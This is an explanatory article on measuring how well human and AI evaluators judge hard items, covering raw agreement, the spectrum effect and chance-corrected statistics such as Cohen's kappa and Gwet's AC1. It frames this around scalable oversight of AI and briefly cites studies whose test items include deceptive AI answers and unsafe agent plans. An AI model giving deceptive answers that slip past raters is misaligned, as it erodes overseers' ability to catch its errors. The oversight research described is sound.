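# Measuring how well evaluators judge hard items: agreement statistics, item response theory and rater-effects models

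## What does it mean to measure an evaluator's skill?

An evaluator is a person or machine that gives verdicts on cases, such as a radiologist who decides whether a mammogram shows cancer, an examiner who marks an essay, or an AI system that checks another AI system's answers. Measuring an evaluator's skill means estimating how often those verdicts are right. Organisations usually take a sample of cases that experts have already judged, have a candidate evaluator judge the same cases, and appoint the candidate if the verdicts mostly match. But most such samples consist largely of easy cases, and a candidate can match the experts on those while judging harder cases poorly.

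Statisticians and psychometricians (who study how to measure abilities, mostly through tests) have worked on parts of this problem since the mid-twentieth century. Some of their methods correct an agreement figure for the matches expected by chance. Others use a single table of answers to estimate both the ability of the people who answer and the difficulty of the questions.

### A non-specialist checks an AI system's answers

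A Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, illustrates the whole problem. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to users, and asked people whether each sentence was factually accurate. They recruited 475 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The participants had passed a filter for general competence but had not been selected for skill at fact-checking. In an illustrative example from the paper, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the chatbot explains that phosphorus and nitrogen feed algal blooms. The participant has to check the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae," and may search the web before deciding.

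Each sentence, together with the question and answer around it, is an *item*, a case that calls for a verdict. Each participant is a *rater*, a term that also covers AI systems. Three specially trained fact-checkers also judged every sentence, and their majority verdict was the *reference label* against which Jain and colleagues scored everyone else. *Raw agreement* is the share of items on which a rater's verdict matches the reference label. (For two raters, it is the share of items on which their verdicts match each other.) Individual participants averaged 75.1%. The most common verdict among the participants who rated each sentence, between five and six on average, matched the reference label on 80.6% of items. An AI rater that the researchers built for the task reached 87.7%.

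These percentages depend on several small decisions. Participants could also answer "Unsupported", "Disputed" or "Doesn't require attribution", and the researchers counted all three as "Inaccurate". They counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so participants who admitted to being unsure scored no better than those who guessed wrong. They also dropped every sentence that at least one of the trained fact-checkers had marked as needing no assessment. None of these decisions is unreasonable, but 75.1% describes how these participants did on these items under these scoring rules, and a different set of sentences could have produced a quite different figure.

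### Why people judge work beyond their expertise

Developers train AI systems partly on human ratings, reinforcing the outputs that people rate highly. If the raters miss an error, training can reinforce it. This mattered less when most outputs were short and easy to check, but AI systems now produce longer and more complex work. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) describe the human at the end of the chain as "fast becoming the weak link". *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), assumes that the AI model has more expertise on the task than the people who rate it, and gives the example of code whose behaviour the raters cannot predict from reading it. Specialists face a similar problem when a task spans several fields. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*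 gives the example of a cardiologist who may be able to rule out one option without being able to say which is right. Research on how to supervise AI systems under these conditions is called scalable oversight, or amplified oversight.

Sometimes a machine can do the checking instead. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, in about 17 million lines of code, too many for anyone to read. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports, the organisation that develops the proof language Lean ran its checker over the code and declared full confidence in the result. Medical advice and legal analysis have no equivalent checker, so a rater still has to judge them, and whoever appoints the rater needs some idea of how good those judgments are.

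Evaluators can judge poorly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave each of 192 lay participants four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time on average. The accuracy a rater would reach by guessing is called the *guessing floor*. Unaided, the participants were right 55% of the time, barely above this floor. After a conversation with a language model they reached 71%, still below the 75% that the model achieved alone.

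Shi and colleagues tested people on a wider range of work, including unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive answers. They collected verdicts from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The most common answer among three raters was right on 62.5% of the items, compared with 65.3% for the AI model. These numbers probably understate how well people do in everyday checking, because the researchers deliberately picked tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. That selection makes the results more useful for studying how people judge difficult work.

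### Agreement with raters, agreement with experts, correctness

When someone calls a rater skilled, they may mean that the rater agrees with other raters, agrees with experts, or is right. A rater can meet one of these standards and fail another, and this happens more often than one might expect.

Researchers often use *reliability* loosely to mean agreement among raters. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* separates agreement, the degree to which ratings are identical, from reliability, the ability to distinguish one subject from another using the ratings. Two raters who mark every sentence "Accurate" agree perfectly, but their ratings don't distinguish between the sentences. Neither measure depends on whether the ratings are correct.

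The experiment by Recchia and colleagues shows how raters can agree and still be wrong. The researchers gave each participant four questions, chosen so that the language model's own answer was right on exactly three. If every participant had copied the model, they would all have agreed on every question they shared, and all would have been wrong on a quarter of their questions. In practice, a conversation with the model moved participants towards its answer even when that answer was wrong, though only roughly half as far as when it was right (0.80 against 1.51 in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a participant gave to the model's answer). Raters who rely on the same source will tend to agree, so their agreement is not evidence that the source is sound. This also applies to AI raters. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out that two language models may both find a political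 analysis "balanced" when a specialist would conclude otherwise.

One can also measure the gap directly by scoring the same raters in two ways. *As if sand were stone* compares two estimates of rater accuracy. One is the share of items on which a rater matches the majority of the other raters, and the other uses an external reference, such as the result of an existing diagnostic test. The majority method overestimated accuracy, as one would expect if raters make some of the same mistakes. When most raters make the same error, it becomes the majority verdict, and they are scored as correct.

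Agreement with experts is a better target, because experts usually know more than the raters they help to select. But an expert's reference label is itself a verdict. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes recorded episodes in which AI agents handled customers' requests. Several automated evaluators disagreed about the episodes, and statistics on their disagreement could not show which was right. The researchers had two people label the episodes without seeing the automated verdicts. On whether the agent had complied with company policy, the two agreed on 65.0% of episodes in the first round and 74.2% later, although both had read the same policy document. They then settled the remaining conflicts and wrote down their reasons. Even with this care, a rater who matches the final labels is matching a settlement between two people who had disagreed on about a quarter of the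 episodes.

*Correctness* is agreement with the facts. A biopsy may later show whether the radiologist was right, and a test run may show whether the code works. AISI's agenda assumes that every output has a true quality that one could in principle know, even if nobody can discern it at the time. Organisations want correctness from raters, but it is usually the hardest of these quantities to measure. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that studies of X-ray image quality often have no reference standard, so researchers compare the raters' scores with each other and study reliability. Expert labels, where they exist, are an imperfect substitute for the facts. Shi and colleagues admitted a dataset to their study only if at least 90% of its labels were accurate, a sensible threshold that still allows some wrong labels.

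### Hard items and ambiguous items

When five raters split three to two on an item, some of them may be careless, or the item may be difficult. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists ambiguity in the item as another possible cause, and warns that a single agreement coefficient is often insufficient for judging quality. Measuring skill requires telling difficulty from ambiguity, because one can score skill on a difficult item but not on an ambiguous one.

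A *hard item* has a correct answer, but a stated group of raters often gets it wrong. The definition includes the group because an item can be hard for some raters and manageable for others. Jain and colleagues examined the 280 sentences on which their AI rater had reported the lowest confidence. On these, the AI rater's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 60.5%, while the accuracy of the human participants' majority verdict fell from 80.6% to 71.3%. The sentences were harder than average for both, but much more so for the AI rater. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from psychometrics, represents hardness as a number on a scale.

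Disagreement among raters is a poor guide to which items are hard, because raters may all choose the same attractive wrong answer. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) gives some evidence of this. Non-specialists marked the passages in biomedical texts that describe a trial's participants, interventions and outcomes. The researchers scored a sentence as difficult when the workers' markings departed from the reference, and the correlations between these scores and the workers' agreement with one another were only 0.30 to 0.34. Looking for disagreement would therefore have missed many of the difficult sentences. The evidence is less direct than it could be, because the reference markings for these sentences came from a predictive model instead of experts.

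An *ambiguous item* is an item for which the criteria do not settle a single correct answer. Whether a comment is "toxic" may depend on the reader's culture, and whether a long answer is "helpful" may depend on how much the reader values brevity. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) counts the instructions and the permitted answers as part of the item, along with the text to rate. This convention is useful because a comment that is ambiguous under vague instructions can be clear under better ones.

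Guerdan and colleagues also explain how ambiguity distorts agreement figures. Most rating tasks allow only one answer per item. Suppose two raters both think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are defensible answers for the same comment. If one ticks "toxic" and the other ticks "not toxic", the data show a disagreement even though the raters hold the same view. If the majority verdict then becomes the reference label, it reflects which way the raters happened to lean, and a later rater scores well by leaning the same way. The researchers propose letting raters tick every answer they find reasonable, which makes the ambiguity visible. They tested five commercial language models as raters of toxic comments. The model that came out best under the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one that came out best once they allowed for ambiguity.

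A hard item and an ambiguous one can look identical in a table of verdicts. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether more expertise, time or evidence would lead raters to agree. These should bring raters together around the correct answer to a hard item, but may not help with an ambiguous one, because raters have no rule for deciding it. An organisation that wants consistent verdicts has to write that rule. Until it does, a score on the item reflects how the rater chooses between equally defensible verdicts.

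### Two raters, A and B

An invented example with round numbers makes it possible to follow the arithmetic of all this. Suppose that an organisation has 1,000 items much like the sentences from the chatbot. Each has two possible verdicts, "accurate" and "inaccurate", and the two are equally common. None of the items is ambiguous. Somebody has already sorted them, by a method that does not matter yet, into 900 easy items and 100 hard ones. Two raters, who could be people or AI systems, have judged them all:

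| | Easy items (900) | Hard items (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A, share correct | 99% | 50% |
| Rater B, share correct | 96% | 75% |

Rater A makes almost no mistakes on the easy items but does no better than guessing on the hard ones. Rater B makes four times as many mistakes on the easy items but gets three in four of the hard ones right. The right-hand column gives each rater's *hard-item skill*, the probability of a correct verdict on a defined set of hard items. An organisation making a real appointment would not have this table, only the raters' verdicts and the experts' labels. We assume for now that all the labels are correct, so a verdict is correct exactly when it agrees with the experts, although real experts are most likely to be wrong on the hard items.

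## Why can high agreement with experts hide poor judgement on hard items?

In most samples the easy items supply nearly all of the matches that make up a rater's raw agreement. Splitting the count in two shows how little the hard items contribute. Let s be the share of hard items in the sample, E a rater's accuracy on the easy items, and H the same rater's accuracy on the hard ones. The easy items make up the remaining share, 1 − s, so:

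raw agreement = (1 − s) × E + s × H

This is a weighted average. E and H depend on the rater, but s depends on whoever assembled the sample. In the example with Raters A and B, s is 0.1, so a rater who improved by ten percentage points on the hard items would gain only one point overall. The two totals are:

| | Correct on easy items | Correct on hard items | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 891 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 94.1% |
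| Rater B | 864 of 900 | 75 of 100 | 93.9% |

Rater A has the higher overall agreement, despite doing no better than a coin toss on the hard items. Only a tenth of the items are hard, so B's 25-point lead on them adds just 2.5 points to B's total. A's 3-point lead on the easy items, which make up the other nine tenths, adds 2.7 points to A's. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction for chance agreement, also ranks A above B.

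An organisation can't work out a rater's accuracy on hard items from the total score alone. Suppose a rater scored 94.1% on 1,000 items, 100 of which were hard. The rater may have been right on all 900 easy items and 41 of the hard ones, or on all 100 hard items and 841 of the easy ones. Accuracy on the hard items could therefore be anything from 41% to 100%. If only 50 of the items were hard, a rater could get the same score with every hard item wrong.

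Samples like this are common in tests of AI raters. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, a 2026 study of language models as raters, seven models compared pairs of answers. All seven were right on 1,847 of the 2,092 items, so those items could not help anyone choose between the models. At least one model erred on each of the other 245, and a model that got all of those wrong would still have scored 88.3%.

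### When two raters change places

Suppose the organisation draws a new sample in which half the items are hard. A's raw agreement falls to 74.5% (half of 99 plus half of 50) and B's to 85.5% (half of 96 plus half of 75). A used to lead by 0.2 points and B now leads by 11, although neither rater has got better or worse at judging easy or hard items.

Two raters can change places in this way only if each is better than the other on one kind of item. Call the first rater's lead on the easy items *d*, and the second rater's lead on the hard items *D*. The first rater stays ahead overall as long as (1 − s) × d is greater than s × D, which is the same as saying:

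s < d / (d + D)

For A and B this limit is 0.03 / 0.28, or about 10.7%. The original sample's share of hard items is just below it, and replacing eight easy items with hard ones would put B first. If one rater is better on both kinds of item, no mix can reverse the order, though the size of the gap will depend on the mix.

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, found a reversal of this kind among real AI raters. Each item consisted of an instruction, a chatbot's response and one criterion, such as whether a list ran from oldest to newest. The rater had to decide whether the response met the criterion. They classed 2,034 items as easy and 1,452 as hard, and tested four models on both sets. They measured each model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on responses that met the criterion and its accuracy on those that did not.

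| | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |

Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b are nearly tied on the easy items but 12 points apart on the hard ones. Qwen3-235B beats o3-mini on the easy items and loses to it on the hard ones. According to the formula, Qwen3-235B and o3-mini should tie when about 30% of the items are hard, though this is approximate because balanced accuracy does not average across the two sets as exactly as plain accuracy does. About 42% of the benchmark's items were hard, and o3-mini had the higher plain accuracy overall, at 81.4% against 77.5% for Qwen3-235B.

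That 42% is high because the researchers started from 20,685 criteria and discarded those on which four AI raters agreed at the first pass. Ordinary work probably contains a much smaller share of hard items, and with that smaller share Qwen3-235B might well have come first. The reference labels for the hard items are also somewhat uncertain, since they came from two language models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI makes both o3 and o3-mini, so o3-mini may have gained from sharing some of o3's mistakes.

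Raters can score lower on hard items when judging one question and higher when judging another. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI raters on 1,248 decisions about citations. Six language models had produced provisional labels, and a person settled the 378 on which they disagreed. The raters were scored with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards a rater for passing good citations and penalises it for passing bad ones. All eight scored lower on the contested decisions than on the full set when judging whether a source was relevant. GPT-5-mini fell from 0.908 to 0.832 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.700 to 0.420, so the gap between them roughly doubled. But three of the eight scored higher on the contested decisions when judging whether the source supported the claim. This may be partly because F1 depends on the share of citations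 that are good, which can differ between the contested decisions and the full set. Some of the contested decisions also may not have been especially hard.

### Radiologists and difficult mammograms

In a much older experiment, Swets, Getty, Pickett and colleagues (1991) measured how difficulty affects people's accuracy. Six radiologists interpreted about 150 mammograms from patients with proven diagnoses, first in their usual way and later with two aids. The aids were a checklist of the most important features and a computer program that combined the radiologists' ratings of those features into a probability of cancer. The researchers then repeated the analysis on smaller and smaller subsets, each limited to harder cases. Accuracy fell steadily and substantially as the cases became harder, with or without the aids.

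A later review by Swets, Robyn Dawes and John Monahan, *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000), gives some of the figures for the full set of 146 cases and for the 56 most difficult. They are given as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen case with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing would give 0.5. On the 56 most difficult cases, the unaided radiologists reached only 0.60. The aids raised this to 0.72, but added only 0.02 over the full set.

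At the same false-alarm rate, the aids helped radiologists detect about 5 more of every 100 cancers in the full set, and about 16 more of every 100 among the difficult cases. A hospital that tested the aids on the full set could easily have decided that they weren't worth the trouble. Swets and colleagues warned that failing to deal adequately with difficulty can distort comparisons between diagnostic methods.

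The figures for the difficult cases probably overstate the effect somewhat. The researchers defined difficulty by the radiologists' unaided judgements, so the difficult subset may include cases that the radiologists happened to judge worse than they usually would. The radiologists would tend to do better on those cases at a second attempt, even without aids.

### The spectrum effect

In medicine, the dependence of measured accuracy on the mix of patients is called the *spectrum effect*. Ransohoff and Feinstein described it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978, arguing that a diagnostic test can look better than it is if the study covers too narrow a range of people with and without the disease. Their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection, which both raised early hopes and then disappointed. They thought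 that a broader range of patients, and diagnoses made independently of the test results, might have prevented the disappointment.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why a test's accuracy varies between populations. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. For example, a person has diabetes if their true fasting glucose is at least 7.0 millimoles per litre. Any measurement contains some error, and a small one can put a person with a true value of 6.9 above the cut-off, but not a person with a true value of 4. People near the cut-off are the hard items, so a test will make more mistakes in a population that contains more of them. A pregnancy test would therefore make fewer mistakes among visitors to an antenatal clinic, most of whom are either definitely pregnant or accompanying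 someone who is, than in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

The effect can be large enough to matter to patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a doctor who reads two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. The first compared patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic. The test detected 97% of the infections and correctly cleared 97% of the uninfected. In the second report, which covered the general population, the figures were 72% and 92%. If one in ten of the doctor's own patients is infected, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of infection based on the first report, but a 50% chance based on the second.

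Studies can unintentionally include too many clear cases. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching text from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to select people whose condition is more clear-cut than it would be in practice. Something similar happens when researchers assemble items to test a rater and drop those on which labellers disagree, because they want labels they can trust. Pan and colleagues dropped items when their two labelling models disagreed, and they acknowledge that this may have removed some genuinely hard cases from the benchmark.

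Some researchers still call the phenomenon spectrum bias, but Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because the variation is real. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* states that an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. Similarly, Rater A's 94.1% is accurate for a mix of nine easy items to one hard one.

### When the overall average is the right measure

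This suggests that raw agreement is a reasonable basis for choosing a rater if the organisation's daily work has the same mix of items as the sample and every mistake does equal harm. Under those conditions, A will make 59 mistakes in every 1,000 items and B will make 61, so the organisation should appoint A, even though A guesses on the hard items. A test with half hard items would have favoured B, the slightly worse choice. Usher-Smith and colleagues' advice to evaluate a test in the population where doctors will use it supports the same conclusion. In practice, a sample of this size is too small to establish a lead of two items in 1,000, but that does not affect the principle.

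The defence depends on both conditions, and often at least one of them fails.

The mix of items can change because the organisation changes what it sends to the rater. Many organisations let a machine handle the routine items and pass the rest to a person, so a person tested on the full range will work mostly on hard items. Swets, Dawes and Monahan suggest something similar for their mammography aids, which hospitals might find practical to use only on difficult cases. The rater can also change the mix. When training on a rater's verdicts reinforces the errors that the rater misses, those errors become more common than they were in the original sample. Leung and colleagues raise a version of this concern. They note that raters with similar F1 scores can differ considerably in how much they lean towards approval or rejection, and that training would reinforce the lean.

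Treating all mistakes as equally serious is also a strong assumption. A makes 9 mistakes on easy items and 50 on hard ones, while B makes 36 and 25. If a mistake on a hard item is k times as serious as one on an easy item, A's weighted total is 9 + 50k and B's is 36 + 25k. These are equal when k is 1.08, so B is the better choice if mistakes on hard items are even 10% more serious. If they are five times as serious, A's total is 259 and B's is 161.

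Mistakes on hard items aren't always the most serious, however. A patient whose blood pressure is just above the cut-off for treatment is hard to classify, but misclassifying that patient probably does less harm than missing a severe case that anyone should have caught. When mistakes on easy items are more serious, the case for A is stronger. An organisation has to find out how serious its different mistakes are, and can't assume that those on harder items are worse.

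The harm a mistake does also depends on its direction. Swets, Dawes and Monahan give the example of technicians inspecting aeroplane wings for cracks. A missed crack endangers everyone on board, whereas a false alarm takes a plane out of service unnecessarily. Raw agreement counts the two mistakes equally. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an AI rater that agrees with experts on routine passes but lets through most of the subtle defects in code. Its overall agreement can stay high even though it fails at the task it was introduced to do. The same source proposes deliberately including rare and consequential cases in the sample and calculating separate error rates for different classes of item.

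Both conditions can fail together. Swets, Dawes and Monahan describe HIV tests whose manufacturers chose the cut-off for a positive result when the tests were used to screen donated blood, and the cut-offs stayed the same when doctors began using the tests on patients. Estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. The consequence of a false positive also changed, from a wasted pint of blood to further tests for an uninfected person.

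Separate figures for easy and hard items can be useful even when both conditions hold. If the organisation could recognise the hard items in advance, it could give the easy ones to A and the hard ones to B. Together they would be right on 891 easy items and 75 hard ones, or 96.6% of the total, which is better than either rater alone.

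## What do chance-corrected agreement statistics measure, and why do they behave paradoxically?

A rater can match the experts without looking at the items. If experts call 95% of a chatbot's sentences accurate, a rater who answers "accurate" every time agrees with them on 95%. Chance-corrected agreement statistics try to discount matches that raters could reach without telling one item from another. Most of them have the same form:

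coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the largest excess possible. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance level, and a negative value means agreement below it. Rater A's observed agreement is 94.1%. Half of the 1,000 sentences are accurate, and if A also calls half of the sentences accurate, chance agreement is 50%. A's coefficient is then (0.941 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.882. The same calculation gives 0.878 for B.

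Observed agreement can be counted directly. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) points out that chance agreement has to be derived from a model of how raters would have answered without any real agreement between them. Different models give different coefficients. The choice of model hardly matters for A and B, because the two verdicts are equally common, but it matters a great deal when one verdict is rare.

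### Ways to calculate chance agreement

Suppose two raters each label every sentence accurate or inaccurate. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of sentences they label accurate, and let p be their average. Statisticians call p₁ and p₂ the raters' *marginals* because they come from the totals in the margins of a table of verdicts.

| Coefficient | Chance agreement for two possible verdicts |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) |
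| Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa | p² + (1 − p)² |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − 2p(1 − p) × M / (M − 1), where M is the total number of verdicts |
| Brennan–Prediger coefficient | 1/2 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p) |

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960. He calculated chance agreement by assuming that each rater gives each verdict at their own overall rate (their marginal), but without regard to the sentence. If one rater calls 90% of sentences accurate and the other 85%, they would both say "accurate" on 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%, of sentences and both say "inaccurate" on 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5%, for a total chance agreement of 78%.

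Scott's pi uses the average of the two raters' marginals for both. Fleiss' kappa extends pi to more than two raters, so despite its name it is closer to Scott's coefficient than to Cohen's. Its observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. For example, if four of five raters call a sentence accurate, six of the ten pairs agree.

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Expected disagreement is the average disagreement between two verdicts drawn at random, without replacement, from the whole pool. This makes alpha almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, calculate that with 100 items, three raters and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, alpha is only about 0.0013 higher. Researchers tend to choose alpha because it can handle missing verdicts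 and any number of raters.

The Brennan–Prediger coefficient ignores the marginals and sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible verdicts. With two verdicts it equals twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it is raw agreement rescaled. Some researchers call this two-verdict form PABAK, for prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa.

Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in the early 2000s. He derived its chance term by assuming that raters judge some items at random and are certain about the rest. With two verdicts, the term is 0.5 when they are equally common and falls towards zero as one becomes rare. Cohen's chance term rises instead when the raters have similar marginals. With more than two verdicts, Gwet's term is the sum of p(1 − p) over all verdicts, divided by one less than the number of verdicts, where p is each verdict's share of the ratings. Zec and colleagues (2017), in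 *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, note that this term can never exceed 0.5.

All of these statistics treat every disagreement as equally serious. If the verdicts are grades from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa and AC2, the weighted form of AC1, give partial credit for near misses, and alpha can do so through a measure of distance between verdicts. The result then depends on how much credit the researcher gives.

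### The same agreement can give a high or a low kappa

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, described two behaviours of kappa that researchers still call paradoxes. One is that kappa can fall sharply when a verdict becomes rare, even if raw agreement stays the same. Suppose two new raters, C and D, judge two samples of 100 sentences. The two verdicts are about equally common in the balanced sample, while most sentences in the lopsided sample get "accurate".

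| | Balanced sample: D says accurate | Balanced sample: D says inaccurate | Lopsided sample: D says accurate | Lopsided sample: D says inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C says accurate | 40 | 9 | 80 | 10 |
| C says inaccurate | 6 | 45 | 5 | 5 |

C and D agree on 85 sentences in each sample. In the balanced sample C calls 49 sentences accurate and D calls 46, so chance agreement is 0.49 × 0.46 + 0.51 × 0.54, or about 0.50. Kappa is 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.70. In the lopsided sample C calls 90 accurate and D calls 85, which gives the chance agreement of 0.78 worked out above. Kappa is now 0.07 / 0.22, or 0.32. The other coefficients split into three groups:

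| | Balanced sample | Lopsided sample |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Scott's pi | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Brennan–Prediger | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Many researchers describe kappa values using Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". C and D would drop from substantial to fair agreement without disagreeing on any more sentences. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

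The reason for the drop in kappa is visible in the counts, though. In the balanced sample, C rejects 51 sentences as inaccurate, D rejects 54, and both reject 45 of the same sentences. In the lopsided sample, C rejects 10, D rejects 15, and both reject 5 of the same sentences. *Negative agreement* is twice the number of shared rejections divided by the total number of rejections by both raters. It is 86% in the balanced sample and 40% in the lopsided one. Positive agreement, the same calculation for "accurate", rises from 84% to 91%. In the lopsided sample, C and D agree very well about which sentences are accurate, partly because nearly all of them are, but poorly about which are inaccurate.

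### Raters who differ more can have a higher kappa

The other paradox is that kappa can be higher when two raters' marginals lean toward opposite verdicts than when both lean toward the same one, even if raw agreement is the same. *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* (Hertzberg, Xu and Haber, 2006) compares tables in which both raters favour the same verdict with tables in which one rater gives that verdict to more than half of the items and the other gives it to fewer than half.

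| | Same lean: D says accurate | Same lean: D says inaccurate | Opposite lean: D says accurate | Opposite lean: D says inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C says accurate | 45 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| C says inaccurate | 25 | 15 | 5 | 35 |

In both tables, raw agreement is 60% and C calls 60 sentences accurate. D calls 70 accurate in the same-lean table but only 30 in the opposite-lean table. Chance agreement is 0.54 when the raters lean the same way (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) and 0.46 when they lean opposite ways (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7). Kappa is therefore 0.13 for the same lean and 0.26 for the opposite lean.

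It seems odd that D gets a better score after moving much further from C's rate of acceptance. Hertzberg and colleagues count this among kappa's paradoxes, but they also give an argument for letting an agreement index rise in such cases. Raters with different marginals are less likely to agree by luck, so the same observed agreement is better evidence that something other than luck produced it.

The counts support this argument. In the same-lean table, D accepts 75% of the sentences that C accepts and 62.5% of those that C rejects, so D's verdict hardly depends on C's. In the opposite-lean table, D is much stricter, accepting 42% and 12.5% respectively, but the gap is 29 points instead of 12.5, so the two raters' verdicts are more closely related.

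Kappa does penalise D's strictness, but only to a degree. Rao and Callison-Burch compare it with *phi*, the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no verdicts. They show that kappa is never further from zero than phi and that, unless both are zero, the two are equal only when the raters' marginals are the same. Phi is 0.13 in the same-lean table, practically the same as kappa, and 0.31 in the opposite-lean table, where kappa is 0.26.

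This paradox therefore seems less serious than it first looks, but an organisation that appointed D because of the higher kappa could still be making a mistake. If C is the expert, D wrongly rejects 35 of 60 accurate sentences in the opposite-lean table and wrongly accepts 25 of 40 inaccurate ones in the same-lean table. Which is worse depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. AC1 happens to be higher for the same-lean table, at 0.27 against 0.21, but like kappa it doesn't account for that harm.

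### Is the low kappa a defect?

Critics of kappa have mostly focused on how it falls when a verdict is rare. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) presented AC1 as a more stable alternative. Zec and colleagues went further and concluded that adopting AC1 would always be appropriate. Citations of Gwet's paper rose from 3 in 2010 to 160 in 2021, and at least one study of an assessment tool was publicly criticized for using kappa instead.

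In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013, with Gwet as a co-author), nine raters, mostly psychiatrists, interviewed 67 patients to diagnose personality disorders. Some pairs of raters had a kappa of 0 and an AC1 between 0.86 and 0.89. Cases like this persuade people because it seems absurd to describe clinicians who almost always agree as no better than chance.

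To see how such numbers can arise, suppose that one clinician diagnoses a disorder in one patient out of ten and the other diagnoses it in none. They agree on 90% of the patients, but kappa is 0 and AC1 is 0.89. Both clinicians may be excellent, but the second gave every patient the same answer, so the data contain no evidence that this clinician can recognise the disorder. A kappa of 0 here is better read as a lack of evidence than as a sign of poor judgement, though readers can't tell this from the number alone.

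Kappa's defenders say that it measures reliability, meaning how well the ratings distinguish one item from another, and that reliability is hard to demonstrate when nearly all the items are alike. Helena Kraemer treated kappa as a reliability coefficient in a 1979 paper on its population model. *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* (1993) uses analysis of variance to show that both Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi can serve as intraclass correlations. An intraclass correlation is, roughly, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items, with the rest coming from the raters. When a sample has few real differences, the same amount of rater error makes up a larger share of the variation.

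One can test this defence with two raters whose skill never changes. Suppose that each is right about 90% of accurate sentences and 90% of inaccurate ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of any sample, because both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. The coefficients depend on how many of the sentences are inaccurate:

| Share of sentences that are inaccurate | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
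|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 |

The critics are right that kappa is not a measure of the raters' skill alone, since it falls by more than half here while their skill stays the same. But AC1 isn't one either, because it rises. (The Brennan–Prediger coefficient stays at 0.64, though only because these raters are equally accurate on both kinds of sentence.)

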